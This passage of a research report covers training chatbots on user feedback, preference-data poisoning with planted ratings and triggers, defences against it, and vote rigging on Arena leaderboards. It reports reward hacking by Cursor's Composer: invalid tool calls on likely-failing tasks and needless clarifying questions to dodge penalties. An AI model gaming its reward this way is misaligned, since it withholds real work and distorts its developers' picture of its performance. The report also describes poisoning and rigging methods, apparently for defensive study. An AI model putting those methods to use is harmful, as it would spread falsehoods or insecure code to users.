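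The team then used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 83.6% to 87.9%, and its average over six benchmarks from 58.1% to 62.6%. Training with a conventional reward model raised the average to 60.4%. When Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size, those with feedback from ten times as many users consistently produced better reward models, as we would expect if individual users' quirks partly cancel out.

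We can't credit the users with all of this. The new reward models started from Qwen3, which is newer than the base models of most competing reward models. The labels also reflect some of gpt-oss-120b's judgement, especially about which refusals were right. But the results show that developers can get useful training data from ordinary conversations without paying anyone to compare answers.

### Using the words of the reply

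A grade from 1 to 4 discards most of what the user wrote. Buening, Hübotter and colleagues keep her words in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* and do without a reward model. They show the model the conversation again, this time with the user's next message included, and measure how the message changes the probability of each token in the original answer:

advantage = log [ P(token, having seen the next message) / P(token, without it) ]

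Suppose the model gave "one" in "one month" a probability of 0.6, which falls to 0.05 once the model has read "No, look at clause 14". The advantage is log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, so training makes "one" less likely in that position. Words that the complaint doesn't affect have an advantage near zero and barely change. If the next message has nothing to do with the answer, nearly all the advantages are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing. The method is called self-distillation because the model learns from its own better-informed predictions.

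The team trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback, and separately on 14,000 random ones:

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard mathematics and coding (Arena-Hard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
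| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The selected conversations improved every score slightly. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a gain of 1.1 points means the model got about six more right. Random conversations produced smaller gains and slightly lowered the mathematics and coding scores. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points in general chat from the selected conversations but lost 1.2 in mathematics and coding.

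The gains came from the users' replies rather than from the old answers in the logs. When the team trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate those answers, its general chat score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

Li and colleagues retested self-distillation with simulated feedback and found almost no benefit. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 49.2 to 49.6, while the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 fell from 49.8 to 48.7. Their own method raised the scores to 55.9 and 53.2. It uses self-distillation only for requirements that every valid answer must meet, and a second component learns when an optional refinement suits the request and otherwise leaves the answer alone. Trained on real feedback, Ministral 3 gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0, with no real change in knowledge. Sorting feedback by how widely it applies seems to matter more than preserving every word of it.

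Self-distillation also depends on the user being right. If the model correctly answers "two months" and the tenant insists that it is one, a model that tends to defer to users will assign "two" a lower probability once it has processed her message, and training will then reinforce the mistake. Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from hostile feedback. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, 50 exchanges were enough for a small model to beat its original version more than 85% of the time by that user's standards. Such fast adaptation is useful in a personal assistant but risky in a model that many people share.

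### Cursor's five-hour loop

Users also show what they think of an answer by what they do with it. Programming tools are a natural place to learn from this, because a programmer either keeps the code a model writes or gets rid of it. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can read files, run commands and edit code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company retrains its own model, Composer, on users' behaviour. Each cycle takes about five hours:

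1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. It converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own coding benchmark, to look for serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

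Because Cursor works this fast, nearly all the data comes from the version it is about to update. Data from an older version would make training harder and increase the risk of continuing to optimise a behaviour after it stops helping. The signal is still noisy, so the team needs large batches to make any progress.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups from users fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, the number of users or margins of error. Some users may have complained less because responses came faster. Cursor has since released Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026).

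Training on behaviour also led to two cases of reward hacking. One involved tool calls, which are the commands Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

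In the other case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor has not published its reward function, but a simple version with invented numbers shows the incentive. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and costs 3 if she rejects it, and a question earns nothing. If p is the chance that she keeps the edit, then

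expected reward for editing = p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

The expected reward of an edit is negative whenever its chance of success is below 75%. An edit with a 60% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, so the model scores better by asking a question, even if the request was clear. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward to stop the decline.

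Meta had the opposite problem, because users of its AI characters rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question. A good assistant asks such questions only when a request is ambiguous, but neither reward distinguished ambiguous requests from clear ones.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but also harder to hide, because people trying to get work done will notice it. In their view, each hack then alerts developers to a flaw in the training system. This is plausible for broken tool calls and needless questions, which are easy to see and count, but less plausible for code that looks right and contains a bug.

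### Is a kept edit a correct edit?

Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. A reward for kept edits captures this only if programmers recognise bad code and remove it. They sometimes don't, as the human reviewers who approved convincing but faulty programs showed. Composer typically gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a bug may take weeks to appear.

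An example with invented numbers shows why the keep rate can't settle the matter. Suppose Composer makes 1,000 edits, of which 850 are correct. Users keep 95% of the correct edits and 40% of the faulty ones, because they don't notice the fault. They keep about 868 edits in total. Now suppose that the number of kept edits rises by 2.28%, to about 887. The model might have become more accurate, or its bugs might have become harder to spot:

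| | Before | More correct edits | Bugs harder to spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct edits | 850 | 886 | 850 |
| Share of faulty edits that users keep | 40% | 40% | 53% |
| Edits kept | 868 | 887 | 887 |
| Faulty edits kept | 60 | 46 | 80 |

The keep rate is the same in the last two columns, but one model leaves 46 bugs in users' code and the other leaves 80. Counting dissatisfied follow-ups wouldn't distinguish the models, since people don't complain about bugs they haven't found. Daily Dose of Data Science lists kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups among the signals that Cursor turns into rewards. If that is correct, Cursor's A/B test measured the behaviour that training had rewarded, which was also the weakness of OpenAI's test of its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

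A discarded edit is an equally uncertain sign of failure, because the programmer may have changed her mind about the feature. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user can be satisfied with an answer without copying it, and that some answers attract more reactions than others regardless of quality. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) found that users' behaviour varies widely and depends strongly on the answer's length.

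ZenML's *reinforcement learning for code generation and agent based development tools* summarizes a discussion in which Cursor's team considered signals that take longer to arrive, such as whether accepted code stays in place, whether users switch to another model and whether they leave Cursor. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

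Programmers can also test code, so Cursor can check its keep rate by testing the edits users keep, whereas a tenant has no similar way to test an answer about a lease. In the example, 5% of the kept edits are faulty if the model has become more accurate, and 9% if its bugs have become harder to spot. A careful review of about 400 randomly chosen kept edits would usually be enough to tell which has happened, provided the reviewers and their tests can find the bugs that users missed.

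## How one user's planted ratings can change a model

Programmers who keep a faulty edit and users who thank a chatbot for a wrong answer are sincere, but someone who plants a rating praises an answer she knows is wrong so that the model will repeat it to other people. She can't write the chatbot's answers or edit its training data, so she seems to have little power over a model that millions of people use. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such a user could change a model with only prompts and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

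### How praise in one conversation affects another

A chatbot's answers vary, and it will write false statements on request, for example in a story. A user who wants it to repeat a falsehood can therefore get it to write the falsehood once and then click thumbs-up. If the developer trains on that rating, the model becomes more likely to write the same thing in similar conversations.

The effect can spread further because the model uses the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in every conversation. Suppose someone wants the chatbot to falsely claim that a certain letting agency always requires three months' notice, so he praises the claim whenever the chatbot makes it. Training may link the claim to his unusual requests, to the agency's name or to both. If it links the claim to the name, a tenant who later asks an ordinary question about the agency may get the false answer. Developers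 rely on the same kind of generalisation when they correct one answer about a lease in the hope of improving others.

### What the planted ratings achieved

Hillel and colleagues simulated the attack instead of trying it on a live product. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, using KTO, a method for training on yes/no labels. In the first test, the attacker supplied 10% of the 2,000 training examples, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback.

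The planted ratings favored statements that treated an invented animal as real. The team asked the model questions with two possible answers, one false and one that the model would have given before the attack. The model chose the false answer 5% of the time before training and 51–65% of the time afterwards. When the team put the false statements directly into the training data, as an insider could, the model chose the false answer 97% of the time.

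A model guessing between two options would pick the false one half the time. The attack therefore clearly removed the model's preference for the right answer, but only the upper end of the range suggests that the model came to prefer the false one.

Another test used invented financial news, such as a sudden 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. With 250 to 1,000 planted examples, the model chose the false story 75–87% of the time. With 1,000 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, it still did so 73% of the time. These results look stronger, but the model already chose the false story 34% of the time before the attack. Comparing odds instead of percentages allows for the different starting points:

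| Test | False answers before | False answers after | Odds of a false answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, planted ratings | 5% | 51–65% | 20–35 |
| Invented animal, direct access to the data | 5% | 97% | about 600 |
| False news, 250–1,000 planted examples | 34% | 75–87% | 6–13 |
| False news, 1,000 planted among 10,000 ordinary | 34% | 73% | 5 |

By this measure, the attack had less effect on the news questions than on the invented animal. The last row is closest to a real service, where most ratings come from ordinary users. Ten ordinary examples for every planted one weakened the attack but didn't undo it.

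General test scores barely changed. Even after the attack with direct access, the model scored 62.9% on a shortened version of the knowledge test MMLU, down from 63.2%, so a developer who looked only at that score would not have noticed the attack.

People rarely ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, however. When the model had to answer in its own words, it gave the false answer at most 16% of the time, and only when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were planted. A developer should notice if half of its ratings support the same claim. An attacker with direct access to the data could raise the figure to 93%, so the model could learn the falsehood, but ratings were a much less effective way to teach it.

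Insecure code was easier to plant. The model left out a security check in up to 60% of its free-form answers to programming requests. This may be because it could already write code without the check, so the ratings only had to change how often it did.

The training method matters too. According to the abstract of the 2026 workshop version of *LLM Hypnosis*, the effect persists with DPO but is much weaker (11%). Experiments in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) may help explain why. With 10% poisoned pairs, DPO taught a Qwen model to prefer the attacker's answer in 99.6% of the poisoned training pairs, but the model produced the attacker's kind of answer for only 7% of new prompts. For a Pythia model, the figures were 98.7% and 30%.

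DPO trains the model to make the attacker's answer more likely relative to the honest one, but the attacker's answer can remain rare. Suppose the probability of the attacker's answer falls from 1% to 0.5%, while that of the honest answer falls from 10% to 0.1%. The DPO loss improves, although the model now gives the attacker's answer half as often.

Hillel and colleagues repeated their tests on Qwen 2.5-7B, which is also small and no longer new. They checked that GPT-5 would write both true and false statements on request, but did not train it on the ratings. They did not filter the planted ratings, and they acknowledge that commercial providers may already have filters that stop such an attack. They have contacted major providers about the attack.

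### Attackers who also write the answers

Other researchers have assumed a more powerful attacker who supplies whole preference pairs, such as a dishonest contractor or someone who adds examples to a public dataset.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative light. They added 3,500 poisoned pairs of answers to the 349,000 pairs in SHP, a Reddit dataset (1%), and 2,000 to part of the HH dataset (4.6%). A language model wrote the poisoned answers to resemble the originals. A reward model trained on the poisoned HH data then preferred the attacker's answers to the original good ones 80–95% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 72%, so the usual accuracy check would not have revealed the attack.

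The team used the reward model to train an 11-billion-parameter language model in three rounds of rejection sampling, keeping the best of 32 answers to each prompt. They counted an attack as successful if the desired mentions increased over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of the final answers. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. In ten of the 12 attacks that aimed for positive mentions, at least 95% of the answers contained one. The model often mentioned the target in answers to unrelated questions, which real users would soon notice.

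In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) made their attacks harder to notice by using a trigger, a fixed phrase that switches on the planted behaviour. They tested 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters. After training on data in which 3% of the pairs were poisoned, the models mentioned a chosen brand or political topic more often when the trigger was present, by an average of 0.7 to 82 percentage points depending on the model. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost normally.

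Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 31 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 78 for the 14-billion and 54 for the 32-billion. In the Llama 2 family, it was 67 points at 7 billion parameters and 12 at 13 billion.

Fu and colleagues also measured how the effect depends on the share of poisoned data. With r as that share and f as the frequency of mentions of Tesla, they fitted this curve for Llama-3-8B:

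log f = 143r − 7.4

Each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies mentions of this target by about four. On Fu and colleagues' curve, the target is mentioned in 0.06% of answers with no poisoned data, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model, but their curve suggests that very small amounts are almost harmless for this target.

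In a second attack, Fu and colleagues used the existing answers but added a trigger to 5% of the prompts and swapped the labels, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. When the trigger was present, the models' helpfulness scores fell by 21–58 points and their truthfulness scores by only 2–20. Hillel and colleagues' weak results on free-form facts are consistent with this smaller effect on truthfulness.

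Tests on newer models are scarce. *DPOison-VL* (2026) tested an attack on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images. With 8% of the training pairs poisoned, the attack kept working through five passes over the training data, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed high. Each pass included the poisoned pairs, so the test doesn't show whether later training on clean data would remove the effect.

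| Study | What the attacker controls | Poisoned share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and ratings | 10% | False choices rose from 5% to 51–65% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Whole pairs | 1–4.6% | 18 of 24 attacks succeeded |
| Fu and colleagues | Whole pairs | 3% | Mentions rose by 0.7–82 points with the trigger |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Whole pairs | 10% | 7% success on Qwen, 30% on Pythia |

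The rows measure different things, so we can't rank the attacks by their results. But they suggest that an attacker who writes the answers can succeed with a smaller share of the data. All of these attacks took place in laboratories, and none targeted a chatbot in public use.

### Why scarce ratings help an attacker

Because most users never rate an answer, an attacker who rates every answer she gets can supply a much larger share of the ratings than of the messages. Suppose ordinary users rate one message in 1,000, which is roughly how often Meta AI's users left a heart. The developer needs ten million messages to collect 10,000 genuine ratings. An attacker who adds 250 ratings sends 0.0025% of the messages but supplies 2.4% of the ratings. If ordinary users rated one message in 100, the same ten million messages would yield 100,000 genuine ratings, and the attacker's 250 would be 0.25%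 of the total.

Her share is much larger on the topic she has chosen:

| Share of messages about the topic | Messages about it, out of ten million | Genuine ratings | Planted share of ratings on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.1 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 96% |
| 1 in 20 | 500,000 | 500 | 33% |

On an obscure topic, there would probably be no honest ratings to offset the user's planted ones. Even on a topic that comes up in one message in 1,000, the planted ratings would outnumber honest ones by 25 to one.

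Researchers disagree about whether ratings on other topics dilute the attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. When the team fine-tuned finished chatbots, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one such attack.

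Those attackers wrote the text themselves and used a trigger that ordinary documents didn't contain, so nothing in the clean data taught the model to respond differently to it. Ratings affect a model less directly than text does. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker may need to add a large number of poisoned pairs to mislead training on a fixed preference dataset. Fu and colleagues' curve doesn't show whether the number or the share of poisoned pairs matters, because they kept the dataset the same size and both rose together. Hillel and colleagues' 73% result is evidence that the attack can work even when ordinary ratings outnumber planted ones ten to one, but they used 1,000 planted examples, four times as many as in our example.

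### Limiting and judging accounts

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings each account can contribute. If a training run accepts at most five per account, an attacker needs 50 accounts to plant 250 ratings. This stops a user with one account, but not someone who can create or buy many. Hillel and colleagues did not test such a limit.

A developer can also judge each user's record. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) trained a small model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. Half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. To find them, the team trained the model on part of the data and compared its predictions with the remaining labels. One method removed only the labels that disagreed with the predictions. Another also removed every label from users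 whose labels disagreed too often.

The team tried a second kind of troll as well, who contributed only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all as safe. These are the model's error rates:

| Method | Ordinary trolls | Trolls who mark only unsafe messages as safe |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users and labels | 12% | 28% |
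| Remove all trolls, with perfect knowledge | 8% | 5% |

Judging users worked well against ordinary trolls but made matters worse against the second kind of troll. Ju and colleagues suggest the filter failed partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. A developer faces the same problem when an attacker plants ratings on a topic that honest users never rate.

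Ju and colleagues also studied real conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of the poor-quality messages to be rude or inappropriate. Again, considering each user's other messages helped to identify the bad ones. This is evidence that public chatbots attract hostile users, but not that those users plant ratings.

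Judging users requires knowing which ratings came from the same person. The method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability and weights their labels accordingly. It probably works less precisely without true rater IDs. A company that detaches ratings from user IDs to protect privacy, as Anthropic does, has to apply any account limits or checks before detaching them.

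### Checking what the ratings teach

The attack that Hillel and colleagues tested depends on prompts that supply the false claim. A developer could therefore discard ratings where the user's message dictated the answer. A crude filter that looks for answers repeating the prompt would also remove many good ratings. For example, if our tenant pastes in her lease, the right answer should repeat clause 14. The filter has to distinguish a document that the user wants the model to read from an instruction about what to say. A language model could probably do this in most cases, but we can't tell from the experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* how many planted ratings would get through.

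Comparing the praised answer with the model's usual answer doesn't separate planted ratings from valid corrections either, because both train the model to contradict its usual answer. If the model usually says one month and the tenant praises the answer "two months", her rating looks as suspicious as an attacker's, and the only way to tell that she is right is to check clause 14.

Checking ordinary ratings' claims against a source is expensive, but planted ratings are cheap to check because they repeat the same claim. In our example, the developer would expect 0.1 ratings on the obscure topic and find 250. One $10 expert review of the shared claim could be enough to decide what to do with all 250.

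Before releasing the new model, developers can also collect claims that recur in praised answers and ask the old and new models plain questions about them. If an attack raises false answers from 5% to 51%, 20 questions would produce about one false answer from the old model and ten from the new one. The difference would be harder to see in free-form answers, where Hillel and colleagues found much smaller effects. The test works only if somebody has identified the claim, and a broad test like MMLU is unlikely to include it.

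### Training that tolerates bad labels

Some training methods reduce the influence of labels that look wrong. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, developed one called R3M. It adds an adjustable term δ to the Bradley–Terry formula for each label:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ)))

loss = −log P + λ|δ|

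The term δ allows training to treat a strange label as a mistake instead of changing the model's scores to fit it. The penalty λ|δ| prevents every label from being treated this way. In ordinary training, a label's influence on the scores is 1 − P, which approaches 1 when the label strongly contradicts them. In R3M, this influence can never exceed λ. If the rejected answer scores three points higher than the chosen one, the label's influence is 0.95 in ordinary training but only 0.5 in R3M with λ = 0.5.

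Bukharin and colleagues combined R3M with DPO to train Llama-2-7B on the HH and TL;DR data, then used Claude 3 Sonnet to compare the results with the starting model. Adding R3M raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. The combination also did better than plain DPO when they randomly flipped labels.

The team did not test coordinated planted ratings on these language tasks. Their mathematical guarantee covers deliberately wrong labels, but only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. In practice, R3M can also miss planted labels because it identifies a bad label by its conflict with the scores, which come from the other labels. If 250 labels support the same false claim and no honest label opposes them, these labels can gradually shift the scores until the conflict disappears.

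Chowdhury and colleagues' version of DPO, rDPO, corrects for random flips, but planted ratings all point in one direction. In Fu and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, rDPO was hardly better than plain DPO. The attack lowered the model's helpfulness and harmlessness scores by an average of 30.0 points with DPO, 28.6 with rDPO and 22.7 with IPO, a variant designed to overfit less. However, with IPO the model's helpfulness strayed further from an unpoisoned model's, even when the trigger was absent.

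*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) still describes defence against deliberate label flips in fixed preference datasets as a research gap, and proposes new versions of DPO to fill it.

More direct evidence supports keeping data sources apart. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a reward model trained only on clean data to choose among the poisoned language model's answers. The reward model chose few of the attacker's answers until they made up most of the candidates. The team did not retrain the language model on these choices, so this is only a partial test of the defence. The result still supports Meta's decision to give user reactions only a minor role in training its AI characters.

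Developers can also examine a reward model's internal activity. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identified 32 patterns in this activity that relate to safety and used them to rank preference pairs. Flipping the labels of a small number of top-ranked pairs made newly trained reward models much worse at judging safety but barely affected their chat scores. Training without the lowest-ranked pairs improved safety judgements. The method needs a known target such as safety, so it would not by itself find a false claim about a letting agency.

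*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that an attacker cannot plant ratings when a program scores the answers, as in mathematics and code, because such training uses no outside preference labels. It also cites an exception in which untrusted computers generate the answers used for training.

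## Vote manipulation on public model leaderboards

Dishonest ratings can also change public chatbot rankings, even if nobody retrains a model on those ratings. The best-known ranking comes from Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a website that started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Arena reports tens of millions of monthly visitors and sells companies evaluations based on those visitors' feedback. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

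### From votes to a ranking

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models whose names are hidden. She votes for one answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the names. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes, much as developers do when training a reward model, but it scores whole models instead of single answers. It reports the scores on the Elo scale used in chess.

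On this scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of the votes between the two. The leading models are much closer together. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-placed model won 58% of the time against the 20th. That is a lead of about 56 points, or an average of about three points per place, so a small error in a score can change a model's rank.

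The votes also help developers decide how to correct their models. Companies test unreleased versions on Arena under code names and use the results to choose which one to release. If one version reads leases more carefully and another is more charming, Arena's visitors may decide which one our tenant gets. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena also shares conversations with developers to help them improve the models they are testing. An earlier version, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, offered them up to 20% of the votes as well. Arena has published some of its votes, and researchers reuse them as preference data, as Wen and colleagues did for one of their reward models.

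### Why votes on other models matter

A voter can help model A without voting for it. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to the Borda count, an election rule in which every voter ranks all the candidates. With three candidates, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. Earlier theoretical work found that Bradley–Terry scores implicitly follow the same rule.

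Suppose 55 voters rank the models B, A, C and 45 rank them A, B, C. B wins by 155 points to 145. If the 45 supporters of A insincerely put B last, A wins by 145 points to 110:

| Ballots | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 × B, A, C and 45 × A, B, C | 145 | 155 | 0 |
| 55 × B, A, C and 45 × A, C, B | 145 | 110 | 45 |

A's supporters can make it win without changing its total by moving points from B to C, a model that nobody thinks is better than B. Each insincere ballot takes one point from B, which leads by ten, so only 11 of A's supporters need to vote this way.

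Arena's visitors vote on pairs of models instead of ranking them all. But if every pair appears equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks models by their average win rates, which are Borda points on another scale. In the example, the insincere votes reduce B's average win rate from 77.5% to 55%, while A's stays at 72.5%. B still beats A by 55 to 45 in votes between the two, so an investigator who checked only the votes involving A would find nothing wrong.

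The same result can arise when every vote is honest. Suppose C is a slightly weaker copy of A. The 45 people who prefer A to B will rank the models A, C, B, and the other 55 will rank them B, A, C. These are the ballots in the second row, so A wins, although B would have beaten A in a contest between the two alone. Arena could not tell the honest case from the dishonest one by the votes alone, because it would have to know that A and C were nearly the same model.

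### Rises of up to 45 places

Fleisig and colleagues tested three kinds of manipulation on more than 100,000 stored votes from Arena, covering 55 models. In strategic voting, a dishonest voter chooses whichever answer helps the target model's rank, even in matchups between two other models. In strategic prompting, people vote sincerely but ask questions that suit the target, for example in a language it handles well. In strategic nomination, somebody enters extra models that usually lose to the target but often beat its rivals.

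The team added up to 10,000 votes or prompts, or up to ten copies of an existing model, and recalculated the ranking. It tried strategic voting both with a full calculation before every vote and with a simple rule that needs no calculation:

| Manipulation | Are the votes sincere? | Largest rise | Models that rose more than ten places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, full calculation | No | 20 places | 23 |
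| Voting, simple rule | No | 15 places | 21 |
| Choice of prompts | Yes | 15 places | not reported |
| Extra models | Yes | 15 places | not reported |
| Extra models, then choice of prompts | Yes | 45 places | 9 |

Strategic voting had the broadest effect. Each model was targeted in a separate test. With the full calculation, every model below second place could gain at least one place. The simple rule worked better near the top, bringing 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the full calculation. Raising a model two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, under 2% of the total. Models just below a group with slightly higher scores were the easiest to raise, because a small gain carried them past several others.

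The rise of 45 places, which involved no dishonest voting, was an extreme case. Only a model in 46th place or lower can climb that far, and just nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places under the combined method. Extra models alone usually raised the target model by one to seven places, although one model rose from 19th to fourth.

The evidence that the choice of prompts can raise a model's rank is weaker than the headline figure suggests. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place with prompts in Hungarian, and another from 38th to 23rd with prompts in Croatian. The team copied stored votes instead of collecting new ones, and accepted any language with at least 20 votes. If a language has only 20, each would have to appear 500 times to make up 10,000, so a model that won a few of them by luck would benefit as much as one that was good at the language. This is consistent with the team's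 finding that gains tended to be larger when the target model's best language had fewer votes. A second test sorted prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematics and produced rises of up to 14 places. Those categories probably contain more votes, so luck would matter less.

### How much voting it takes

Two studies from January 2025 simulated vote fraud on about 1.7 million stored Arena votes. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who votes only when she believes one of the two models is her target. Raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to fourth took 322 votes, and raising it to first took 3,127. Because the target seldom appeared, the attacker had to start about 18,000 conversations to cast the 322 votes and about 206,000 to cast the 3,127. Low-ranked models needed fewer votes,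 partly because they had received fewer to begin with. The model in 129th place climbed four places with 381 votes.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who also voted strategically in conversations without the target model. The targets started around 92nd out of 129. When the attacker always knew which models she was judging, 20,000 votes raised them by about ten places on average, compared with four if she voted strategically only when the target appeared. The targets rose five or six places even when they never appeared in her conversations, which confirms on a large set of real votes the Borda example's lesson that votes on other models can change the target's rank. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the attacker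 sometimes misidentified them, targets rose three to five places on average.

All these numbers depend on how many votes the leaderboard has. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total. Arena's leaderboards for coding and search have about as many votes as the dataset in that study, so 2% would be about 2,000. The main text leaderboard has more than five million, so 2% would be more than 100,000. These figures are rough because the live site ranks about 300 models, and a given change in score moves a model more places when its rivals' scores are closer together.

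Strategic votes could also affect models trained on Arena's data. If many of the votes favour one company's chatbot, a reward model may learn to give that chatbot's style higher scores, much as planted ratings can teach a model a chosen claim.

### What the rules allowed developers

A developer can also gain an advantage when every voter is honest and nobody breaks a rule. A company could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) counted 27 private versions that Meta tested on the site in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models. The paper discloses that several members of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

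Picking the best score inflates it even if all the versions are equally good. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. If each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, then on average

highest of 2 scores = true score + 0.56σ
highest of 27 scores = true score + 2.0σ
highest of 50 scores = true score + 2.25σ

In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the effect could exceed 100 points. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulation's random error was arbitrary. The company calculated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points. That implies a standard deviation of about five points in the random error, and therefore a gain of about ten points from 27 tests. LMArena called such boosts minimal, but ten points are worth about three places near the top of the 2026 leaderboard, where places are three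 points apart.

Singh and colleagues submitted identical copies of one model to LMArena, and one copy ranked several places above another. LMArena replied that the difference was noise, because scores such as 1069 and 1054 had overlapping margins of error. LMArena was right that the scores gave no evidence of a difference in quality, but this supports the criticism, because a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from noise.

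LMArena also argued that private testing helps companies find their best model. Choosing the version people prefer is a legitimate way to use feedback when the versions really differ, but the winner's score is still likely to be too high, so it needs new votes. LMArena said that the error fades as these arrive, and in September 2025 it began to mark scores from anonymous tests as "preliminary" until it had collected enough new votes. If the old votes stay in the calculation, 2,000 new votes would reduce an 11-point error based on 3,000 votes to 6.6 points. Using only votes cast after the release would remove the error at once.

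Access to data was another point of dispute. A company receives more data when its models appear more often, and Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Most of that gap comes from a difference in definitions. Singh and colleagues gave separate figures for fully open-source models (8.9%) and models whose developers released only the weights (29.7%), which add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in the first months of 2025.

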